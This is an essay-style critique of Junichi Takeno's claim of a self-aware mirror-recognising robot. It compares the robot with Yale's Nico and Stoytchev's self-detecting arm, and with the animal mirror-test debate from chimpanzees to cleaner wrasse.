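# Skeptical responses to Junichi Takeno's claim of a self-aware robot

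## Takeno's robot and the claim made for it

In 2005 Junichi Takeno, a robotics researcher at Meiji University in Japan, reported that a small wheeled robot could tell its own reflection in a mirror from another robot of the same make. He called the ability mirror image cognition and presented it as a demonstration of self-awareness. The claim spread quickly through the press late that year, and Takeno has maintained it since, including in the second edition of his book *Self-aware robots* (2022).

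In this dispute, self-awareness means having a concept of oneself or knowing that one exists. The sceptical case is that Takeno's robot only sorts inputs into "self" and "other", which falls short of that. Few published critics discuss the robot by name. Most of the relevant arguments come from an older dispute about animals and mirrors, which began with the American psychologist Gordon Gallup.

### The mark test

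Gallup's mark test is the standard test of whether an animal recognises itself in a mirror. In *Self-Recognition in Primates* (1977), he describes giving each chimpanzee ten days alone with a full-length mirror. At first they treated the reflection as a stranger, but after two or three days they began using it to groom places they could not otherwise see and to pick food from between their teeth. Gallup then removed the mirror, anaesthetised them, and painted a red, odourless dye on one eyebrow ridge and the top of the opposite ear. After they recovered, he counted how often they touched those spots without the mirror. When he brought it back, the touches rose more than 25-fold. Chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror ignored the dye, as did monkeys of three species after up to three weeks with one. Gallup, Anderson and Shillito argue in *The Mirror Test* that an animal can work out whose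 image it is seeing only if it already has a sense of self. Other psychologists dispute this inference.

Takeno cites this work, but his robot did not take the mark test. Nobody marked it, and no trial required it to find anything on its own body. He took the link between mirrors and self-consciousness from the animal research, but designed a new test around his own definition of consciousness.

### Consciousness as consistency

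Takeno defines consciousness as the consistency of cognition and behaviour, where cognition means understanding a behaviour and behaviour means carrying one out. In *The Self-Aware Robot* (2006), a booklet for general readers, he says that consciousness serves to keep the two kinds of information in agreement. *Conscious Robot That Distinguishes Between Self and Others and Implements Imitation Behavior* (Suzuki, Inaba and Takeno, 2005) goes further, claiming that the definition explains almost all conscious behaviour in humans.

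Inaba and Takeno's *Consistency between Cognition and Behavior Creates Consciousness* gives the reasoning behind this definition and sets out the plan for a mirror experiment. It starts from two ideas that were prominent at the time. One is the mirror neuron, a nerve cell that fires both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another perform it. The other is the psychologist Merlin Donald's theory that early humans communicated by imitation long before they had language. An imitator has to perceive another person's action and turn it into their own, so imitation involves both halves of the definition at once. The imitator also has to keep track of who is doing what. Inaba and Takeno conclude that human self-consciousness grew out of learning by imitation. This is why Takeno told Staedter (2005), in *Robot Demonstrates Self Awareness*, that imitation is the best evidence of consciousness.

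The same paper contains an early version of the idea behind the mirror experiment. Inaba and Takeno suppose that a person watching a moving hand compares the movement they see with the information they use to move their own hand. The person takes the hand for someone else's if the two differ widely, and for their own if they differ only slightly, as with a hand in a mirror. Inaba and Takeno offer this as a conjecture and do not test it. The paper's experiments measure how fast small simulated networks learn logical operations such as XOR and NOT.

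Takeno's claim depends largely on how he defines consciousness. If consciousness is consistency between cognition and behaviour, then a robot built with that consistency is conscious by construction, and a mirror can only illustrate this. If the word keeps its ordinary meaning, the definition itself needs defending, and the evidence from mirror neurons and human evolution shows at most that imitation and consciousness are connected in people. In *A Robot Succeeds in 100% Mirror Image Cognition*, Takeno (2008) acknowledges that the robot's program follows from "my subjective definition of consciousness".

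### How the machine works

The robot was a Khepera II, a small commercial model that Takeno's group fitted with its own software. It sensed its surroundings by infrared and could move forward, move back or stop. The software consisted of modules that Takeno calls MoNADs, short for Module of Nerves for Advanced Dynamics. A MoNAD is a recurrent neural network, in which some of the output returns as input at the next step.

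Komatsu and Takeno (2010), in *Research and Development of Conscious Robot*, give the clearest account of the network's parts. One side identifies the current behaviour from the sensors, feedback from the robot's own last movement and the result of the previous step. The other side selects the next behaviour. Both sides run through a shared group of artificial neurons, the engineering counterpart of the mirror neuron, where cognition and behaviour are supposed to become consistent. A further layer holds a label for the behaviour just identified and feeds it into the next round. The developers train each module by supervised learning, in which they give it the correct outputs for sample inputs.

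The robot in the mirror experiments had three MoNADs. The imitation MoNAD classified the partner's movement and made the motors copy it. The distance MoNAD made the robot back off when the partner was close and advance when it was far away. The settlement MoNAD was above these two and constrained them. Takeno describes the three as simple systems of reasoning, feelings and association. Little should be inferred from these labels, since the "feelings" system, for example, is a rule for keeping a certain distance.

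Coloured lights showed the robot's internal states. According to Staedter, two red lights came on when the robot was performing behaviour it classed as its own, two green lights when it registered behaviour by the other, and one blue light when it was both recognising a behaviour and imitating it. In Takeno's 2008 description, the blue light marks each step where the robot's behaviour matches its partner's.

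At every step the robot observes its partner, copies the movement and compares the two behaviours. The coincidence rate is the share of steps at which they match. If the rate passes a fixed threshold, the program classes the partner as "self"; otherwise it classes it as "other". The program uses only movement, not appearance. Takeno chose this design because no human being has ever seen their own face directly, so he thought a robot should also start without complete information about itself. The method is closely related to what other researchers call contingency detection, which means picking out what one controls by how closely it follows one's own motor commands.

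### The experiments and their figures

Takeno dates the successful trials to 1 September 2004. His 2008 paper reports three. In the first, the robot imitated its reflection in a mirror that returned 98% of infrared light, compared with about 85% for an everyday mirror. In the second, it faced a nearly identical robot, which it controlled by cable so that both carried out the same commands. In the third, Takeno removed the cables and gave the other robot the same software, and the two robots imitated each other. Komatsu and Takeno later repeated the work with a different small robot, the e-puck, and a system of six MoNADs, some of which represented states such as "pain" and "solitude". In one trial, they also added a delay to the cable signals.

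| Partner | Khepera II (Takeno) | e-puck (Komatsu and Takeno) |
|---|---|---|
| Own reflection | about 70% | about 95% |
| Twin controlled by cable | about 60% | about 76% |
| Twin controlled by cable, with a delay | no such trial | about 36% |
| Independent twin that imitates back | about 50% | about 49% |

For the Khepera II, Takeno set the threshold at 60%, the match rate of the cable-controlled twin. He regards that twin as part of the robot's body, comparable to a human hand, because it moves on the robot's instructions. Anything that matches the robot at least as well as this twin therefore counts as self. The rule includes the reflection and excludes an independent twin, but it also counts a second physical robot as self whenever the first one controls it.

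Takeno explains the order of the rates by the growing complexity of the partner. The more that comes between the robot's command and the movement it sees, the worse the match. With a reflection, only imperfect reflectivity and stray infrared reduce the match. A cabled twin adds floor friction, slight differences in motors and sensors, and its own program for executing commands. An independent twin adds a whole conscious system. The delayed e-puck result fits this explanation, since a late signal was enough to lower the match rate of a cabled "hand" below that of an independent robot.

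The Khepera II figures are hard to judge because Takeno's 2008 paper gives neither the number of trials nor any measure of variance. He writes that the three rates changed over time but never crossed. The sample size matters because the gaps are only ten points. If each rate came from 100 independent steps, the difference between 70% and 60% would have a standard error of nearly seven points and could well be due to chance. With 1,000 steps, the standard error would be about two points and chance would be an unlikely explanation. The e-puck results are more convincing on this point, with a gap of 46 points between the reflection and the independent twin. Even there, the order of the rates changed, because the cabled twin matched better than the reflection for a time before its rate fell.

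Takeno, Inaba and Suzuki (2005), in *Experiments and examination of mirror image cognition using a small robot*, list four steps for demonstrating mirror image cognition. In the fourth, the robot imitates another that moves at random. A figure that moves as the robot does might be a reflection, another individual copying it on purpose, or one that happens to make the same movements. The imitating twin is there to exclude deliberate copying, and the random robot to exclude chance. Raúl Arrabales also includes this "automatic" robot among the four in his blog post summarising the experiments, *Can a robot pass the mirror test?* Yet no coincidence rate for it appears in the 2005 abstract, his summary or the 2008 paper, and neither the abstract nor the summary supplies the missing trial counts and variance. The rate matters because the test robot copies whatever it faces, so it will agree to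 some extent with any partner, and the random condition would have shown how much.

### How 70% became 100%

The title of the 2008 paper announces a success of 100%, although the measured rate for the Khepera II was still about 70%, and Takeno concedes in the text that it had not reached 100%. He had changed what he counted. The 70% means that the robot and its reflection did the same thing at roughly seven steps in ten. The 100% refers to the classification that follows. The rate for the reflection was always higher than the rate for the cabled twin, so the program always classified the reflection as "self", and Takeno counts this as complete recognition, on the condition that all the robots have the same functional specifications.

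The threshold came from the same experiments it was then used to classify, so although scoring a classifier by its verdicts is legitimate, the perfect score does not predict how often the robot would be right in new experiments. The condition also limits the claim. Takeno says the robot cannot tell itself from every other robot, because a partner with better mobility and sensing would count as part of the self.

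The press understood the number differently. Staedter wrote that the robot understood the mirror image to be itself 70 per cent of the time, and that Takeno hoped to reach 100 per cent within a year. On that account, the robot failed to recognise itself in almost a third of cases, a much weaker result than a rate of matching movements that is always above a threshold. She also reported that the blue lights flashed less often in front of the mirror than in the other experiments. This is hard to reconcile with the 2008 paper, in which the blue light signals a match and the mirror produces the most matches. Takeno refers readers to the Discovery News coverage for details of the experiments and does not mention the discrepancy. Lytle wrote in a later magazine piece, *Self-aware robot may help restore lost limbs*, that the robot recognised itself almost 100 per cent of the time.

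### Press and public reaction

Staedter's article appeared on the Discovery News website on 21 December 2005. It included one outside comment, from Thomas Bock of the Technical University of Munich. He singled out the network's independent nodes, which sit at different levels and can be linked and activated, as innovative, but the article does not quote him on whether the robot was self-aware. A day later, Boing Boing's *selfaware robot* (2005) relayed the story more cautiously than the original headline, calling the result "arguably a step toward self-awareness".

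Readers of Slashdot, a discussion site for programmers and engineers, were mostly unimpressed. In a thread started by the user shinyplasticbag, one commenter objected that self-awareness means "I know I exist" and not merely "Hey! That's me!" Another argued that the robot had only detected which of two images its movements affected, and that nobody would credit it with a sense of self tied to a traffic light if it controlled one. A third posted a dozen lines of mock code that they thought would flash the right lights. These are lay reactions to a news story, and few of the commenters seem to have looked at Takeno's papers. Still, the first two objections challenge the two inferences on which his claim depends.

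Arrabales, who had read the 2005 paper, was less critical. He accepted that the robots in some way pass a mirror test but was reluctant to call them self-conscious. He preferred to credit them with access consciousness of the image, meaning that its content is available for reasoning and controlling action.

The subtitle of Takeno's 2006 booklet presents it as a response to the reactions to Discovery News. In it, he counted more than 26,000 websites that had carried the story within a couple of weeks, acknowledged that opinions were divided, and restated his definition of consciousness.

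### The argument in three premises

Takeno does not think that passing a mirror test is enough to make a machine conscious. In 2008 he dismissed rival work, including that on Yale's humanoid robot Nico, as an engineering approach that cannot explain human cognition, however successful it may appear. He argues that his own robot differs because its architecture follows from a theory of consciousness. His claim therefore depends more on his definition of consciousness, and less on the mirror result, than the headlines suggested.

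Takeno has also wavered over what the robot recognises. The 2008 paper says the robot judges that the reflection "is the self", but a few paragraphs later describes the reflection as a special kind of other that feels like part of the robot's body. In *The world has started paying attention to robots with human consciousness*, a 2018 article for Meiji University, he wrote that the robot judged its image to be "something special although it still recognized it as others". He and Komatsu are firmer on the last step, calling awareness of one's image in a mirror a proof of self-consciousness.

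1. The robot tells its own reflection from other robots identical to it.
2. To tell one's reflection from identical others in this way is to recognise oneself.
3. Recognising oneself in a mirror shows self-awareness.

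## Whether matching movements amounts to recognising oneself

Suppose premise 1 is true, and Takeno's robot does tell its reflection from an identical robot. Premise 2 adds that in doing so the robot recognises itself, meaning that it treats the image in the mirror as an image of itself and not of another individual. Sceptics can reply that the robot only measures how closely another object's movement matches its own, and that "self" is the label its program gives to a high score. On this reading, the program never determines whose image it is facing. The robot would have acted the same if Takeno had named the two results "high" and "low", since Takeno describes no step at which the result affects what it does next.

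If the robot recognises itself, its output should depend on whether the partner is in fact itself. If it only measures how closely the partner's movements match its own, its output should change whenever the match becomes closer or looser, even with the same partner.

### What changes the verdict

Takeno's explanation of the different rates fits the deflationary reading. The causes he gives, such as imperfect reflectivity and floor friction, all concern how well two movements match rather than who the partner is. By the same reasoning, a dull enough mirror would lower the reflection's rate below the 60% threshold, and the robot would class its own reflection as another robot. Takeno used an unusually good mirror and reports no trial with a poor one.

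The cabled twin is a harder case for Takeno. Because its match rate sets the threshold, the twin gets the same label as the reflection, even though it is a separate machine opposite the robot. Anyone who recognised themselves in a mirror would treat the two differently, because the reflection is an image of them and the twin is another object. The robot cannot mark that difference because it has only two labels.

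The delay trial comes closest to a direct test. Komatsu and Takeno kept the twin, the cable and the commands, and changed only when the signals arrived, yet the match fell to about 36%. As a rough comparison, two unrelated robots that each moved forward, moved back and stopped equally often would match a third of the time, so the delay may have removed most of the detectable connection between the machines. Komatsu and Takeno mark the point on their graph where the robot had to stop treating the twin as part of itself and began treating it as another, although the same robot was still controlling the same twin. They say they have drawn no conclusions from this and that it needs further study.

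Takeno concedes that a superior robot would count as part of the self, which weakens his claim of self-recognition. He adds that no conceivable "super-robot" could outdo the robot's own mirror image. Even if he is right, the program does not rank its partners. It faces one at a time and compares the match rate with a fixed threshold, so an independent robot that scored 65% would count as self, however well a mirror might have scored. The mirror image does not always score highest either, since the cabled e-puck outscored it for a while.

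The result is less impressive than it sounds because the program ignores appearance. Staedter introduced the robot as one that could tell its mirror image from "another robot that looks just like it", which suggests a difficult discrimination, but identical looks make the task no harder. The other robot's similar motors and sensors matter because they make it move in a similar way.

The coincidence rate also does not distinguish which of the two is following the other. The robot copies its partner at every step, so their movements may match because the partner is following the robot or because the robot is copying the partner well. Strictly speaking, contingency detection concerns only whether the partner is following. The trial with a randomly moving robot could have separated these two explanations, but its figure is missing.

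### The comparison with a limb

Takeno responds to the problem of the twin by comparing the twin to a human hand. In his view, whatever the robot controls is part of the robot. The reflection matches the robot even better than the twin does, so he places it "closer to the self than a part of the self" and concludes that the robot may count it as the self. He thinks the same idea would explain why a mirror box can relieve pain in a missing limb, and why a patient might come to feel that a sufficiently capable artificial limb is their own.

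The comparison has some merit, because it gives a reason for putting the twin on the "self" side, so the verdict is not simply a mistake. Kevin Gold and Brian Scassellati, computer scientists at Yale, used a similar idea in their work on robots. In *Learning About the Self and Others Through Contingency* (2005), they suggested that the physical self might be both what one can immediately control and what can experience sensations. A human hand meets both conditions, but the twin meets only the first, because Takeno describes commands going out along the cable and no sensations coming back.

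Even if control is enough to make something a limb, the coincidence rate is a poor measure of control. Takeno's program stopped labelling the delayed twin "self" even though the robot still controlled it. The program would also give that label to a superior robot, which would be under its own control. Takeno's argument about limbs therefore cannot justify either result.

The argument also doesn't justify its step from a part of the self to the self. A hand is part of a person, and a reflection is an image of one. Neither becomes the person by matching the person's movements more closely. A cursor may follow someone's intentions better than their numb foot does, but they don't conclude that they are the cursor. The Slashdot commenter made much the same point by imagining a robot in control of a traffic light. Takeno's reply implies that the light would be one of the robot's limbs if it responded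 promptly enough.

### Nico's first system

The Yale group worked with Nico, a humanoid robot with a head, a torso and an arm, and the proportions of a one-year-old child. In 2004 Michel, Gold and Scassellati reported that Nico could pick out its own movement by its timing, including in a mirror. Left alone, Nico moved its arm at random and recorded how long after each motor command its camera first detected motion. It kept the middle 95% of these delays as its window, then labelled any motion that began within that window after a command as "self".

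Gold and Scassellati reported in 2005 that the average delay was about 600 milliseconds and that the window changed very little after two minutes of training. To test the system, they asked a person to shake her hand as soon as Nico moved. In 15 of 44 trials, Nico labelled some part of the hand as its own motion, a false-positive rate of 34%. They considered this moderately good under demanding conditions. The result also illustrates the deflationary reading, because Nico classified the person's hand as "self" whenever she reacted at the right moment.

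The researchers working with the robot Nico did not claim that it could pass the mark test. It labelled only the parts of itself that were moving at the time, so it could not have connected a touch on its body with the rest of the figure in the mirror.

### Nico's Bayesian system

The later version replaced the time window with a comparison of probabilities. Gold and Scassellati (2007), in *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"*, gave Nico three models of what might be causing an object to move:

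- **Inanimate.** The object appears to move at random, because of camera noise or because someone has dropped it.
- **Self.** The chance of seeing motion depends on whether Nico's own motors are running, which Nico knows.
- **Animate other.** This is a copy of the "self" model with the motor activity hidden. Nico has to infer from the motion whether the other agent's "motors" are running.

For each object in view, the program calculates how probable the observed motion would be under each model, multiplying in the new evidence with every frame. It gives the "inanimate" model a prior probability of 0.8 and each of the others 0.1, since most things in a room are not alive.

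Nico first watched its own arm for four minutes without a mirror. It began with every motion probability set to 0.5, and nobody told it which object was the arm. It learned that the chance of seeing the arm move in a given frame was about 0.73 when the motors were running and 0.11 when they were not. The chance of random motion was about 0.02. Gold and Scassellati then fixed these values and put Nico in front of a mirror. Afterwards, Nico watched Gold for two minutes as he sat almost still, drank water or juggled. They repeated the procedure 20 times, restarting the learning each time, and Nico classified both the reflection and Gold correctly in every trial. It usually needed only one complete arm movement to class the reflection as "self".

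With the values Nico learned, the label "self" requires little evidence. Suppose Nico sees an object move in two successive frames while its own motors are running. For "self", the prior times the likelihood is 0.1 × 0.73², or about 0.053. For "inanimate", it is 0.8 × 0.02², or 0.00032. "Self" is now about 167 times as likely as "inanimate", even though "inanimate" started eight times as likely.

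"Animate other" is harder to tell apart from "self". Nico initially assumes an even chance that the other agent's motors are running. If their state does not change between the two frames, the likelihood is the average of 0.73² and 0.11², or about 0.27, so "self" is ahead by only two to one. If the object moves while Nico's motors are still, the likelihood of the two frames is only 0.11², or 0.012, under "self" but still 0.27 under "animate other", which puts "animate other" ahead by about 23 to 1.

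| Model | Prior | Probability after two frames of motion, Nico's motors running | Probability after two frames of motion, Nico's motors still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self | 10% | 66% | 4% |
| Animate other | 10% | 34% | 95% |
| Inanimate | 80% | 0.4% | 1% |

The evidence for "self" also grows when the reflection and the arm stop together. Nico has information that its own motors have stopped, whereas "animate other" would require a hidden set of motors to have stopped at the same moment by chance.

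Gold and Scassellati's experiment with the robot Nico is better evidence of contingency detection than Takeno's. Nico moves at random instead of copying, so a match cannot result from its imitating what it sees. It learned by watching its arm directly and was shown the mirror only afterwards, whereas Takeno set his threshold using the same experiments he then judged with it. Gold and Scassellati also report the number of trials. However, their "other" was a person who was not trying to copy the robot, and they did not test Nico against a second Nico.

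Better evidence of contingency detection would still not show that a robot recognises itself. Gold and Scassellati acknowledge that Nico only classifies its physical arm and the arm in the mirror as two instances of the same "self" category. They suggest that the human understanding of the image as an illusion or a representation of oneself is probably the hardest thing to reproduce. Premise 2 requires at least the beginnings of that understanding, and neither Nico nor Takeno's robot can represent the difference between a body and its image.

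### Detecting oneself by timing

Alexander Stoytchev, a roboticist at Iowa State University, gives a more general account in *Self-detection in robots* (2011). The paper builds on work by the developmental psychologist John S. Watson, who proposed that infants find their own bodies by learning the usual delay between a motor command and the movement they see. Stoytchev's robot arm made 500 random movements over about 45 minutes while a camera tracked six coloured markers on it, and learned that its delay was a little over one second. The robot then treated a movement as its own if the movement came between about 0.78 and 1.29 seconds after a command, which is within 25% of the learned delay.

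One well-timed movement could be a coincidence, so the robot kept two scores for each marker. The necessity index is the share of the robot's commands that the marker followed with a well-timed movement. The sufficiency index is the share of the marker's movements that were well timed. If a marker makes a well-timed movement after each of two commands but also moves twice at other times, its necessity index is 1.0 and its sufficiency index is 0.5. To count as "self", a marker needed more than 0.75 on both. Stoytchev later calculated the necessity index separately for each type of command, because a marker on the shoulder does not move when only the wrist does.

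This pair of scores would suit Takeno's argument about limbs better than the coincidence rate, since it measures whether the object responds to the robot's commands and whether it moves without them. Stoytchev also tested the method on an imitator by editing his footage to add a second arm that copied the first 0.66 seconds later. The method correctly classed all of the second arm's markers as "other", and almost none of their movements fell within the time window. But an imitator that started within about a quarter of a second of the robot would fall inside the window and could count as "self". When the copying arm was present during the learning stage, the robot learned a delay of 1.36 seconds, which was wrong for both arms. Stoytchev regards constant mimicry as too unlikely in real life to count against the method. That is reasonable if the goal is for a robot to find its own hand, but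 Takeno's experiments were about telling a reflection from an imitator.

In his last experiment, Stoytchev showed the robot live video of itself, taken by a second camera, on a television. After he corrected for the times when parts of the arm were off the screen, the robot extended the label "self" to five of the six marker images on the television. It missed the yellow one because the marker's colour on the screen was too close to the wall's to be tracked properly.

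Stoytchev calls what his robot does "self-detection" rather than self-recognition, which he says needs a much more detailed representation of the body. But he considers it plausible that self-recognition develops out of self-detection. This possibility is the best case for premise 2, because it would make contingency detection an early form of recognising oneself and not just a substitute for it.

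Human development gives this idea some support, but it also shows that the two abilities are different. Stoytchev cites an experiment by Flom and Bahrick in which five-month-old infants wore socks with luminous dots and saw only the dots on a screen. They could tell a live display of their own legs from a recording of another infant's. Yet children do not usually recognise themselves in a mirror until they are about two, well over a year later. Takeno therefore cannot assume that detecting what follows one's own movements is enough for self-recognition. The gap does not prove that it isn't enough, since younger infants may lack something else the mirror test demands, such as the skill or motivation to reach for a mark. Takeno says that a solution must account for how people who cannot recognise their reflection become able to, but his three experiments do not follow this development.

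### The claims to be first

Both groups have a claim to being first. In his 2006 booklet, Takeno calls his robot the world's first success in mirror image cognition. He dates the experiments to 1 September 2004, and in his 2018 article for Meiji University he says that his group announced the results in 2004. The paper he cites for the experiments, *Experiments and examination of mirror image cognition using a small robot*, comes from a June 2005 conference in Finland. Michel, Gold and Scassellati published their work on Nico in the proceedings of a 2004 conference in Sendai, Japan. Yale Alumni Magazine's *I, robot*, an undated profile of Scassellati's research, calls Nico the first machine able to identify its own reflection.

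The work on Nico was published first. Takeno's experiments may have been earlier, but he dates them from memory in a later paper and gives no details of the 2004 announcement. His claim to be first therefore holds most clearly if it means the first robot to do this with an architecture he regards as conscious, or the first to do it against a robot of the same make. Other roboticists do not seem to have treated his work as the starting point. Stoytchev's review of earlier research on robot self-detection discusses both Nico systems but does not mention Takeno.

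### Opposite conclusions from similar robots

The two groups built machines that do much the same thing but drew opposite conclusions. Takeno reasoned that his robot must have some self-consciousness, because recognising oneself in a mirror is a sign of it. Gold and Scassellati argued that the mirror test may have nothing to do with self-awareness, since Nico can do the task with a few simple calculations. They suggest the test may only measure how well an organism adapts to new kinds of visual feedback. They took their result as support for the psychologist Robert Mitchell's theory that mirror self-recognition comes from kinesthetic-visual matching, the comparison of felt movement with seen movement.

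Scassellati was blunter in Yale Alumni Magazine, calling the method "this dumb simple algorithm". He said self-awareness generally implies an ability to think and reflect about oneself, which Nico does not have.

The Yale researchers Gold and Scassellati are more cautious about robots, but their argument also relies on premise 2. They describe what Nico does as mirror self-recognition and infer that this does not require social understanding. If Nico only detects contingency, the inference is too strong. They have shown that a machine can sort moving objects into "self" and "other" without social understanding, but an animal that uses a mirror to inspect its own face may be doing something more. They can accept this correction and still hold that Nico is not self-aware. Takeno would find it harder to accept, because without premise 2 his experiments show that his robot detects matching movement,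 and he still has to show that there is a self it recognises.

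## Whether passing a mirror test shows self-awareness

Takeno took his third premise, that recognising oneself in a mirror shows self-awareness, from research on animals. Psychologists who study animals have argued about this premise for half a century. They mostly agree that chimpanzees recognise themselves in mirrors, but disagree about what a chimpanzee must know about itself to do so.

### What an animal needs in order to pass

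Gallup argues that an animal without a sense of self could not know whom it was seeing in a mirror. Gallup and colleagues define self-awareness, in its simplest form, as the ability to become the object of one's own attention. They think an animal that knows its own mental states can use them as a model for the minds of others, so a species that fails the mirror test should also show no sympathy or deliberate deception. In support, they point out that children start using personal pronouns, showing embarrassment and forming autobiographical memories only after they recognise themselves. But many abilities appear at around the same age, and the order in which they appear does not show that they depend on a single self-concept.

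The psychologist Robert Mitchell thinks much less is needed. In his account, an animal first learns that mirrors show accurate images of the things in front of them. It also has a rough, moving picture of its body's outline, which it gets from feeling its own movements. It notices that this picture and the figure in the mirror look alike and move together, and infers that the figure is an image of its body. This process, called kinesthetic-visual matching, does not require the animal to think about its mind or its past. Mitchell (2015) continues to defend the model against critics.

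The philosopher Alexandria Boyle argues in *Mirror Self Recognition and Self-Identification* that both accounts are inadequate. She objects to Gallup's because nothing in a mirror task draws attention to an animal's psychological properties. She objects to Mitchell's because untrained monkeys don't recognise themselves in mirrors, though they should if knowing what one looks like and how mirrors work were enough. Monkeys can see much of their own bodies, and they can use mirrors to find food or even to guide a hand that they can see only in the mirror.

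Boyle argues that animals that fail the mirror test lack "objective self-awareness", the capacity to think "that's me" about something seen from the outside. An animal that feels hunger doesn't have to work out who is hungry, but it does have to work out who the figure in a mirror is, and it can get this wrong. To get it right, the animal has to connect the self that feels hunger with an object in the world.

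If Boyle is right, a modest version of premise 3 is true, namely that an animal that passes the test is aware of itself as an object, though it may have no idea of itself as a thinking being. This gives little support to the claim that Takeno's robot is self-aware, because Boyle's "me" is a representation that directly affects what its owner does. A chimpanzee that sees a mark on "me" reaches for its own brow, but the robot's label "self" leads to nothing comparable.

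### Trained pigeons and monkeys

Nautilus' *When Does a Consciousness Test Not Test for Consciousness?* (2014) describes a 1981 experiment in which the behaviourist B. F. Skinner and his colleagues Robert Epstein and Robert Lanza set out to show that an animal could pass a mirror test without any self-concept. Over ten days they rewarded three pigeons with food for pecking at blue dots on their own bodies, and then for using a mirror to find dots on the wall behind them. Finally they put a dot on each bird's chest and fitted a bib that hid it from direct view. The pigeons found the dot in the mirror and pecked at the matching place on the bib.

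Epstein (1986) made a more general objection in *The Self-Concept and Other Daemons*. He argued that saying a girl predicts her own behaviour well because she has an "accurate self-image" only describes what she does in other words. He compared this to explaining a liquid's slow movement by its viscosity.

Gallup and colleagues replied that the experimenters had trained the response the test was meant to measure, which was like giving people the answers to an IQ test. They noted that the pigeons never went on to preen themselves at the mirror, whereas chimpanzees inspect themselves there before anyone marks them. Critics also doubted the result because several teams had failed to repeat it, but Emiko Uchino and Shigeru Watanabe of Keio University replicated it in 2014. The primatologist Frans de Waal told Nautilus at the time that the behavior took enormous effort to train, while apes and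 elephants showed it spontaneously. Yet de Waal (2019), in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, still called the pigeon study impossible to replicate, citing only a chapter from 1994.

Researchers later trained rhesus macaques, which normally fail the mirror test. They held the monkeys in front of a mirror, projected an irritating laser spot onto their faces and rewarded them for touching it. After thousands of trials, the monkeys touched purely visual marks on their own faces. Boyle reports that, unlike the pigeons, they also showed some self-directed behaviour. But de Waal points out that the monkeys also touched marks on walls and on other monkeys, and he compares their success to that of a monkey taught to type a line of Shakespeare.

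Gallup defends the mirror test by counting only spontaneous success, which is a problem for Takeno because his group trained its robot. Gallup's standard therefore puts the robot in the same category as the trained pigeons. In Takeno's favour, his group trained the robot to imitate, not to give a particular answer at the mirror. However, the group also set the rule that a high coincidence rate means "self".

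### The cleaner wrasse

The most serious recent challenge to Gallup comes from studies of the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish. Masanori Kohda's group in Osaka marked the fish's throats with a brown spot that looked like a parasite. After seeing the spot in a mirror, the fish scraped their throats on the bottom of the tank. In *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*, Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025) report that 37 of 38 fish passed in two of the group's later studies. None of ten fish scraped the mark when it was blue or green. Kohda and colleagues conclude that many other species may have failed the test only because the mark meant nothing to them.

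Gallup draws the opposite conclusion. He told Hakai Magazine, in *Is This Fish Self-Aware?*, that only chimpanzees, orangutans and humans have convincingly passed, and that wrasse have a "hardwired preoccupation" with blemishes of this kind. He suggested to National Geographic that a scraping fish may be trying to alert what it thinks is another fish to a parasite on that fish's throat. The fish's indifference to blue spots doesn't rule this out, because a fish that thought it was looking at a neighbour would ignore them too. De Waal raised a separate worry. The researchers injected the marks under the skin, and although invisible injections produced no scraping, the combination of irritation and a visible mark might have done so.

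*Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans* (Kohda, Bshary and colleagues, 2023) reports that wrasse with no experience of mirrors attacked photographs of themselves and of strangers. After passing the mirror test, they attacked their own photograph less but kept attacking those of strangers. Their response to composite pictures depended on whose face was shown, not whose body. Unmarked fish also scraped their throats when they saw a photograph of themselves with a brown spot painted on, but not when they saw a stranger with one. Irritation from an injection cannot explain this scraping, because these fish had not been injected. If scraping were a warning to another fish, they should have scraped when they saw the marked stranger too.

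A photograph doesn't move, so the fish cannot recognise it by matching movements. Kohda and colleagues infer that wrasse have a mental image of their own face and so have "private self-awareness", meaning awareness of one's inner states. The psychologist Alain Morin (2023), in *Self-awareness in fish?*, replied that a mechanism nobody has thought of yet might explain the result without a mental image. He argued that even if the fish do have such an image, this would show only a "single, tiny, aspect" of private self-awareness and would not show that they have access to their emotions, goals or memories.

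Morin's second point is stronger than his first, which would apply to almost any experiment. Many fish can remember a neighbour's face, and remembering their own need not involve any more insight into their minds. Matching may still play a part, because the fish recognised their photographs only after spending time with a mirror, and they could have learned which face was theirs by seeing it move as they did.

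The newest experiment on wrasse tests how quickly they learn. Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, marked nine fish before they had ever seen a mirror. Seven began by attacking the reflection. All nine then spent typically about 14 minutes making movements that seemed to test whether the reflection moved with them. Six scraped or tried to scrape off the mark within two hours, the fastest after about half an hour. Sogawa and colleagues argue that associative learning would take longer, so the fish must have had a sense of self already. Research on robots gives a reason for caution, since Nico watched its arm for only four minutes to learn what it would use to classify its reflection.

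Jordan, a co-author of the first wrasse study, drew a weaker conclusion than others in the group, telling the Sierra Club in *“Self-Aware” Fish Raise Questions About Animal Cognition* that chimpanzees may well be self-conscious but that the mirror test cannot establish it. The list of species reported to recognize themselves in mirrors continues to grow. In *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales*, Mildener, Buchman and colleagues (2026) tested four belugas at the New York Aquarium. Two used the mirror to look at themselves, and one of these passed a mark test.

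### Self-awareness by degrees

De Waal rejects the assumption that a species either has self-awareness or lacks it, and compares self-awareness to an onion that grows layer by layer. He thinks every animal needs some concept of itself, since even a monkey has to know whether a branch will bear its weight. Monkeys that fail the mark test still respond differently to their reflections than to strangers; female capuchins made about 38 times more eye contact with their reflections than with unfamiliar monkeys. De Waal puts apes at the top of the scale and macaques, and perhaps wrasse, in the middle. He wants researchers to stop treating the mirror as the decisive test.

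On this view, a robot could occupy one of the lower layers, but that would give Takeno's claim little support. Kohda and colleagues point out that any animal that moves has to relate its own actions to what it senses next. If that counts as self-awareness, they say, then it goes back to the earliest animals with central nervous systems, and roundworms and insects have it too. At best, contingency detection puts Takeno's robot in the same group as these animals, which qualify without a mirror test.

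De Waal's scale also ranks creatures that most researchers already assume to have experiences. The 2020 paper *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* makes this assumption explicit and describes the lowest grade of self-consciousness as registering some experiences as from inside the body and others as from the world outside. A robot that sorts its inputs into "self" and "other" meets that description only if its inputs are experiences, which is part of what Takeno has to prove.

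### When the mechanism is known

Nobody can trace in detail what happens in a chimpanzee's brain when it touches a mark on its brow during a mirror test. Self-awareness is one explanation, and the touch is evidence for it if a chimpanzee without self-awareness would probably have failed the test. In Takeno's robot, by contrast, the matching rule fully explains the label "self", so self-awareness isn't needed to explain the result.

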